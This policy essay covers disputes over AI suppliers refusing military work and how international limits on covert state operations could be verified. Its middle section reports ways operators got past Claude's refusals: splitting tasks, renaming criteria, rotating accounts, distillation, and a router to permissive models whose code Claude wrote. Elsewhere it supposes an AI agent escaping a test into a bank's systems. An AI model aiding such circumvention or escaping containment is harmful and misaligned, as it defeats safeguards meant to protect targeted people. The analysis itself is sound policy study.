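On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while what Congress said about the law points to different threats.

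Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If the September ruling stands, other suppliers will know that insisting on limits can lose them far more business than a single contract.

### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Hegseth acted against Anthropic. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract allows "all lawful purposes" but rules out domestic surveillance of Americans. It also bars the model from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI runs the model on cloud servers, keeps its own safety software running, and involves staff with security clearances. It said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, and that it opposed Anthropic's designation.

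OpenAI can check for itself whether some of these protections are being followed, but they mostly protect Americans. The clause on intelligence work requires officials to follow American privacy and surveillance law when they handle private information, but it does not mention the non-intervention rule. In March the Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. The CIA is outside the Pentagon, so it would need an agreement of its own.

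Google accepted looser terms in April. Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* cites a report by The Information that Google and the Pentagon agreed the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The contract reportedly doesn't let Google veto lawful uses. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Alex Turner, a scientist at Google DeepMind, called the limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

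Fortune (2026) reports that xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms and that only Anthropic refused, so the Pentagon had plenty of alternatives. Similarly, when Google decided in 2018 not to renew its Project Maven contract after thousands of employees protested, other companies took over the work.

### Should a company be able to refuse?

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) makes the democratic argument for deferring to governments, saying that companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone". Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of an AI company. If the few companies that make the best models all refused the same operation, they would nearly have a veto over foreign policy, even though they have commercial interests and see little of the intelligence. Commanders also need to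 know that their software will work, and people could die if a model refused a request during a rescue.

This argument is much stronger for an open war than for a secret operation. Voters cannot judge a coup attempt they have never heard of, and Congress may learn of a secret military operation only afterwards. A supplier may be one of the few parties outside the government with a chance to object. Its refusal makes officials justify the operation to someone who doesn't work for them, although they can still go ahead by hiring another company or building their own model.

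That makes the right to refuse worth protecting, but it is an unreliable safeguard. It depends on what a few executives think, and secrecy rules could stop a company from explaining its objection publicly. Laws would be more reliable. OpenAI says it supports laws on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-risk military uses, but it does not mention covert action against foreign governments.

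### How operators get around refusals

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse gives evidence about refusals, including many that failed to prevent misuse. An Iranian operator used Claude to build spying tools aimed at people inside Iran, with download pages that presented the tools as software for evading censorship. Anthropic says Claude refused nine out of ten obviously malicious requests. The safeguards worked less consistently when the operator split the project into small web-development tasks spread over later sessions.

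Other operators got past objections by changing the wording. In the Central African Republic, Claude objected that a system for scoring journalists was politically biased, so the operator gave the criteria neutral names and kept using it. When Claude refused requests from the Istanbul company that targeted Malaysian voters, the company negotiated milder language until it could continue. Two units linked to Iran's security forces had trouble when they openly asked for profiles or propaganda, but Claude built much of the surveillance software they wanted. Programmers ask for similar code every day, so such requests are hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

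An intelligence service with an approved account might not need these tricks, because a request to translate messages from a foreign barracks looks the same whether the service wants to prevent a coup or organise one. Refusing all such requests would make a model useless for legitimate intelligence analysis, but if the model accepts them, the company has to trust the customer's purpose.

Account bans are also easy to evade. One propagandist in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. In May 2026 Anthropic banned a reseller that served virologists in countries where the company does not offer Claude, but the reseller was back within days. Its developers then built a system that sent prompts to more permissive models when Claude would probably refuse them. They described this to Claude as a fix for excessive refusals, and Claude wrote much of the code.

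Still, even a ban that lasts a few weeks may disrupt a campaign timed for an election. Refusals also leave a record that investigators can use to find the operator, if the company can see the conversation.

### Closed networks and models a state controls

AI companies can see least of how their models are used in the most secret operations. OpenAI accepts that its visibility "may appropriately be limited" in highly sensitive settings. The company might know only that an agency had bought the service. OpenAI says government overseers should be able to inspect how officials use the model, with audit logs if necessary. That would help if the overseers were independent and had time to read the logs.

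A company cannot cut off a government that has already downloaded an open-weight model. Users can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and a licence that forbids military use is very hard to enforce. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted Meta's Llama model for military intelligence, although Meta's terms prohibited military use. Anthropic similarly has no control over Mali's surveillance system, because it runs on local models.

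States can also combine a company's hosted model with one on their own network. Anthropic describes a researcher in China, with apparent links to the army's Academy of Military Sciences, who used Claude to write software for suppressing air defences. The software's default scenario came to include 12 targets in Taiwan. The researcher had also connected the software to a model on an internal network, so that model could keep working with it after Anthropic closed the account.

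Training one model on another's answers (distillation) may narrow the gap further. Anthropic says operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude between May and July 2026 to improve Qwen. Claude's safeguards do not carry over to a model trained this way. Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying Claude, but the danger is real because Alibaba releases many Qwen models as open weights, which anyone can download.

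A state that owns an AI developer, or can compel one to help, has even less to fear from a refusal. A government research institute in Abu Dhabi publishes its own open-weight models, called Falcon, yet the operator whom Anthropic linked to UAE officials used Claude. Claude may have been better or more convenient, but either way the ban took away something the operator valued. Losing access probably matters least for propaganda, which older models already write well, and most for breaking into well-defended networks. Even there, AISI estimates that open-weight models are only months behind closed ones.

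### Do threat reports name the companies' own customers?

Anthropic's September report names officials or agencies of the UAE, Iran, China and Mali as being behind operations or as their intended beneficiaries. Some were customers, since they or their contractors had opened accounts. But no American agency appears as an offender in the cases on influence, cyber operations, surveillance or conventional weapons.

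Anthropic may have published no cases of misuse by American agencies because the agencies followed the rules, because secrecy laws prevented publication, or because it has a limited view of classified work. Anthropic also shares its findings with government authorities, which is sensible when it catches a Russian spy but becomes a problem if one of those authorities is the offender.

OpenAI plans to build "case law" from its decisions on national-security work, but promises to share it only within the company. Both companies could publish how many exceptions they have granted to intelligence agencies, and for what broad purposes, without exposing any particular operation. Outsiders could then at least tell whether an agency had permission to run influence campaigns or break into foreign networks.

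## Could states agree on limits and check that they are kept?

No company can stop a government that runs its own model, but another government might persuade it to hold back by agreeing to do the same. States have promised several times not to meddle in each other's politics, in addition to the general ban in international law. They have mostly struggled to check whether the other side was complying, and to punish it if it was not.

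### Promises since 1933

On 16 November 1933 the United States recognised the Soviet Union, and President Franklin D. Roosevelt and the Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, exchanged letters promising not to interfere in each other's affairs. In the letters, collected in *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (1933), Moscow promised to refrain from any act "overt or covert" that might harm American security or order, including propaganda for a violent change of government. The promise covered every organisation that the Soviet state funded or controlled, even indirectly. Moscow also promised not to let any group that aimed to overthrow the American system operate on Soviet soil. Roosevelt made the same commitments for the executive branch, within the limits of American law.

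The Communist International (Comintern), which existed to promote revolution abroad, kept its headquarters in Moscow. According to the US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt)*, Washington considered it a violation for the Comintern to discuss the American Communist Party's activities at meetings on Soviet territory. The Comintern discussed them again at its congress in the summer of 1935. The American ambassador delivered a protest on 25 August, and a Soviet official told him before reading it that Moscow would reject it (Bullitt, 1935, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*). The Soviet government then replied that it had accepted no obligations concerning the Comintern. Washington issued another public warning but did not break off relations.

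The breach was public, since the Comintern publicised its congress. The promise failed because the Soviet government denied responsibility for the Comintern and the US government valued diplomatic relations more than enforcement. A state that used a private contractor to run propaganda accounts could deny responsibility in the same way today.

A wider attempt followed with the *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* (1936), a League of Nations treaty. Governments agreed to stop broadcasts from their territory that incited people in another member state to disorder, and to correct false statements likely to damage international understanding. The convention took effect in April 1938, but the worst offenders were not members. Italy had walked out of the conference and the Soviet Union signed with reservations, according to *In Cause of Peace* (1936)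 in New Zealand's Evening Star. Nazi Germany and Japan stayed out, as did the United States. In Parliament, a British member asked the government whether the convention would prevent Britain from answering propaganda by countries that had not joined (Hansard, 1937). In January 1938 the BBC began broadcasting in Arabic, partly to counter Italian radio.

The most successful of these promises was much narrower. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to help its own companies. The agreement still allowed ordinary espionage. The security company FireEye tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China, and reported in 2016 that their successful intrusions had fallen from more than 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

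The agreement can't account for all of that decline. FireEye dated its start to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the armed forces and tightening his control over them. FireEye also saw only some of the world's networks, and the remaining hackers may have become better at hiding. The US threat of sanctions shortly before the agreement probably helped to secure it. In November 2018, during a trade war between the two countries, Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well beyond the agreement's limits, which Beijing denied.

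The United States turned down Russia's offer of a broad mutual promise not to interfere in domestic politics, so compliance was never tested. BuzzFeed News reported in December 2017 that a deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had gone to Washington that July to make the offer. American officials did not trust Moscow, which denied having interfered in the 2016 election, and they worried that the promise would oblige them to stop supporting civic groups in Russia. Russia's foreign minister later cited the 1933 letters as a model, and President Vladimir Putin repeated the offer publicly in September 2020.

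These cases suggest that a promise is more likely to last if both sides agree on what it forbids and the injured side has a penalty ready. It also helps if a breach is hard to hide. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy gave a conditional assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba, and it never has. The whole world would have seen an invasion. Within a year, however, he had approved a new programme of secret, deniable sabotage there.

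### Why software is harder to inspect than missiles

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows what good verification looks like. The United States and the Soviet Union together destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each sent inspectors to watch the other do it. Each also stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories to check what left it. Missiles are easier to verify because they are large, have few civilian uses and cannot be copied quickly.

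An AI model that writes propaganda can also write advertisements and schoolwork, so banning ownership would make no sense. Whether the law is broken depends on how someone uses the model. A ban would also be hard to verify, because a government could surrender a model to inspectors and keep a copy on a disk.

Inspection can also destroy the capability it is meant to check. A missile still works after an inspector has counted it, but a tool for breaking into networks usually depends on a flaw that the target has not noticed. Once an inspector sees the tool and learns about the flaw, the target can fix it. Honest states would therefore lose their best tools, while a state that cheated would keep its best by showing inspectors only lesser ones. Intelligence services would also be reluctant to reveal which networks they had entered for ordinary spying.

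A victim that discovers an operation must still establish who was responsible. Malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false clues pointing to North Korean hackers. Researchers recognised the clues as false, and the American and British governments later blamed Russian military intelligence. AI could produce such clues easily, for instance by writing code comments in a rival's language.

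*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how far the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) could carry over to AI. The agency checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military purposes. As part of this work, it accounts for uranium and plutonium, because a shortage may mean that someone has diverted some. Copying an AI model creates no such shortage, so most proposals for verifying AI agreements focus on chips, which inspectors can count.

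### How AI verification would work

The best-known proposals are designed for rules on large-scale AI, such as a rule that a developer must test a powerful model before releasing it. Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of checks for sites with thousands of advanced chips. One layer is built into the chips, two use separate monitoring devices, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a state which defeated one would probably still be caught by another. A full system might work as follows:

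1. Chip makers give every advanced chip an identity and enter its owner and location in a registry. Very few companies can make such chips, which makes this step easier than it sounds.
2. Inspectors visit data centres and compare a random sample of chips with the registry. They use satellite images and electricity records to look for sites that nobody has declared.
3. The operator keeps a record of each job: which model ran, on what data and when. It gives inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of the record, a short code that reveals nothing about the contents but would change if anyone altered them later.
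4. Devices on the cables between chips save samples of the traffic. Inspectors choose a few at random, and the operator repeats those calculations on a computer that both sides trust. If the results differ, the record was false.
5. The chips themselves sign certificates of what they ran, which inspectors can check without seeing the underlying data.
6. Inspectors interview staff, and a protected channel lets employees report hidden work.

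Parts of this system already exist. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had built software that could help show which country a chip was in. But certificates are trustworthy only if the chip's owner cannot tamper with the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from the protected parts of Intel and AMD processors. A state with months of access to chips in its own building could attempt much more. The registry would also need Chinese chip makers to take part, because China is buying few of the American chips it is still allowed to import and is developing its own.

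Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are cautiously optimistic in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at Oxford University. They describe workable ways to check some agreements, but expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile AI devices such as weapons. The initiative's researchers define an ideal scheme as one that proves compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets safe. That is plausible for a rule about the computing power used to train a model, but much harder for a rule about covert action, because the secret a state wants to protect is often the breach itself.

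A brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board describes verification as independently confirming how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested it properly, according to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*. An intelligence service could pass all three checks and then use the model to plan a coup.

### A million propaganda accounts

Suppose a state runs a million fake accounts from a data centre with 100,000 chips, and a treaty allows inspectors in. Each account produces 20 posts or replies a day, and each post or reply takes 2,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model reads and writes). That makes 40 billion tokens a day, or about 460,000 a second. If a server with eight chips handles 10,000 tokens a second, the operation needs about 46 servers, or roughly 370 chips, which is less than 0.4 per cent of the chips in the data centre.

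| What inspectors check | What they could learn | What they could not learn |
|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Whether all 100,000 chips are there | What any chip has been doing |
| Power and network sensors | Whether chips are probably training a model or running one | What the model is writing |
| Workload records | Which model ran, when, and for which customer | Who is behind the customer |
| Repeated samples | Whether the records are true and, if the treaty allows it, what the text says | Whether anybody posted the text under a false name |

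If the campaign accounts for a share *p* of the work and inspectors examine *n* random samples, the chance that at least one sample comes from the campaign is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is about 0.37 per cent, 300 samples give a chance of about 67 per cent. But that sample would only show a computer writing a complaint in Spanish about electricity prices, which a market research company might also produce. To recognise it as propaganda, the inspectors would have to read many messages and trace where they went, which would expose the private messages of the data centre's other customers.

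A more limited search might help. If a social media company found suspicious posts, the data centre's operator could compare their fingerprints with those of text produced there. Anthropic did something similar when it matched a post about Moldova to Claude's exact output. But changing a single word would defeat a simple fingerprint.

The state could also easily avoid inspection by putting the 46 servers in an ordinary office building, where they would use about half a megawatt of electricity and be very hard to spot from space. Baker and colleagues' methods are meant for sites with thousands of chips. Lowering the threshold to a few hundred would bring in large numbers of universities and companies, and a smaller propaganda campaign would still fall below it. Social media companies are better placed to find the accounts because they can see a million users logging in and behaving alike.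 Data-centre inspection would be more useful against a state trying to build a decisive lead in AI, because that would take far more chips.

### Limits that need less inspection

Other proposals depend less on looking inside a rival's computers.

| Proposal | Who proposed it | What would be a breach | Who could detect it | What would follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tampering with election systems | Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, 2018 | Disrupting voter rolls, counting or results | Election officials and security companies | Public blame, sanctions or countermeasures |
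| Joint attribution body | Microsoft and RAND, 2017 | Withholding evidence that members had agreed to share | The body's investigators | A published finding, with penalties left to states |
| Shared incident evidence | UN members, through a directory of national contacts opened in 2024 | Ignoring a request about an attack from one's territory | The state that asked | A complaint, and less help in return |
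| Crisis hotline for AI | The United States, in talks with China in 2026 | Failing to report an agreed kind of incident, or not answering | The other state, if it learns of the incident | Probably only a protest |
| Public non-interference pledge | Russia, in 2017 and 2020 | Interference, which the parties would have to define | Intelligence services, journalists and AI companies | Embarrassment, and perhaps the end of the pledge |

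The ban on tampering with elections is the most promising of these. The state whose election was tampered with controls the evidence, so no inspector has to enter the attacker's country. Great powers would also give up less than under a general promise of non-interference, since they could still comment on foreign elections or fund civic groups.

The commission, an international group of former officials and experts, proposed banning operations "intended to disrupt" the technical infrastructure of elections. That wording does not cover intrusions that only copy data, as when Russian military intelligence copied voter records from a state election system in Illinois in 2016. An intruder who can copy a voter roll may also be able to delete it, so banning any unauthorised entry would be safer. Intelligence agencies would lose little, because voter rolls are seldom their most valuable targets.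 The ban would still not cover propaganda, and a country with poor security might not notice an intrusion until after the vote, if at all.

A joint attribution body would address doubts about who was responsible for an attack. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called in 2017 for an independent organisation that could investigate attacks and publish its evidence. RAND researchers, in a study that Microsoft commissioned, suggested leaving governments out so that they could not steer the findings. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is an encouraging precedent. Its members voted in 2018 to let it name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. In 2020 its investigators blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks, and a year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Syria and Russia rejected the findings, and Assad stayed in power until rebels overthrew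 him in December 2024.

Investigators of chemical attacks can test soil and interview survivors. In a cyber case, the strongest proof may come from a spy or from access to the attacker's network, and no government wants to reveal such sources. A body that relied on evidence from American AI companies would probably expose more operations by rivals of the United States than by US agencies.

Sharing evidence about incidents could be especially useful when an AI agent has exceeded its instructions. If an American agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese bank's systems, Washington would have a strong interest in quickly telling Beijing that it was an accident. But Washington could say the same after deliberate sabotage. The agent's logs could help to distinguish the two cases because they should show what it had been told to do, although the state handing them over could edit them. The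 logs would be more convincing if the agent's operators had given fingerprints of them to a neutral party before anything went wrong.

Hotlines can prevent misunderstandings, but they cannot stop an operation that a government has decided to carry out. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to use their nuclear communication links for cyber incidents as well. The Obama administration used one to send Russia a warning on 31 October 2016, eight days before the presidential election, but the leaks of stolen Democratic emails continued. No evidence has emerged that Russia altered the vote count, though nobody outside Moscow knows whether it had planned to. Hotlines also depend on the other side answering. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart.

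Public pledges are easy to make and easy to break. They can still help officials who oppose an operation, because those officials can point out that exposure would now make their government look dishonest as well as aggressive. Politicians who stand to benefit from interference can make pledges too. Since 2019, the Transatlantic Commission on Election Integrity, a group of politicians and business people, has asked candidates to promise not to use stolen material or spread deceptive fake videos. This promise can be checked without inspectors because journalists can see whether a candidate quotes hacked emails.

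### The US-China talks of 2026

The United States and China first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026 they added AI to their regular trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and open a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported.

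According to the Chinese account in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that China and the United States could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) points out that the White House did not define an incident. Before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threatened national security. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said after the summit that dialogue must not turn into "global governance". An international inspectorate for data centres therefore has little chance of American support at present.

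In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said a further dialogue in Shenzhen would cover shared testing methods and a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

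China's published account is vaguer. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes no military agreement. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The leaders may have agreed to more than Beijing published, or Bessent may have described a shared sentiment as a commitment. Neither account mentions a way to check compliance, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remain.

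Even if states strictly followed a rule about human involvement, it would do little to prevent regime change. Trump ordered the raid on Caracas himself, and human officers approved the targets in Iran. Nothing published from the talks covers propaganda, election systems or the overthrow of foreign governments.

The incident channel could become more useful if Washington and Beijing defined an incident. They could start with AI agents that enter election systems, power grids or nuclear command networks without permission, whoever sent them. Each government would report any such intrusion that came from its territory and answer the other's questions within a fixed time. This would need no inspectors and would not oblige either government to admit to spying elsewhere. It would leave out smaller countries, which are the most likely targets, unless Washington and Beijing agreed to take their calls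 too. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.
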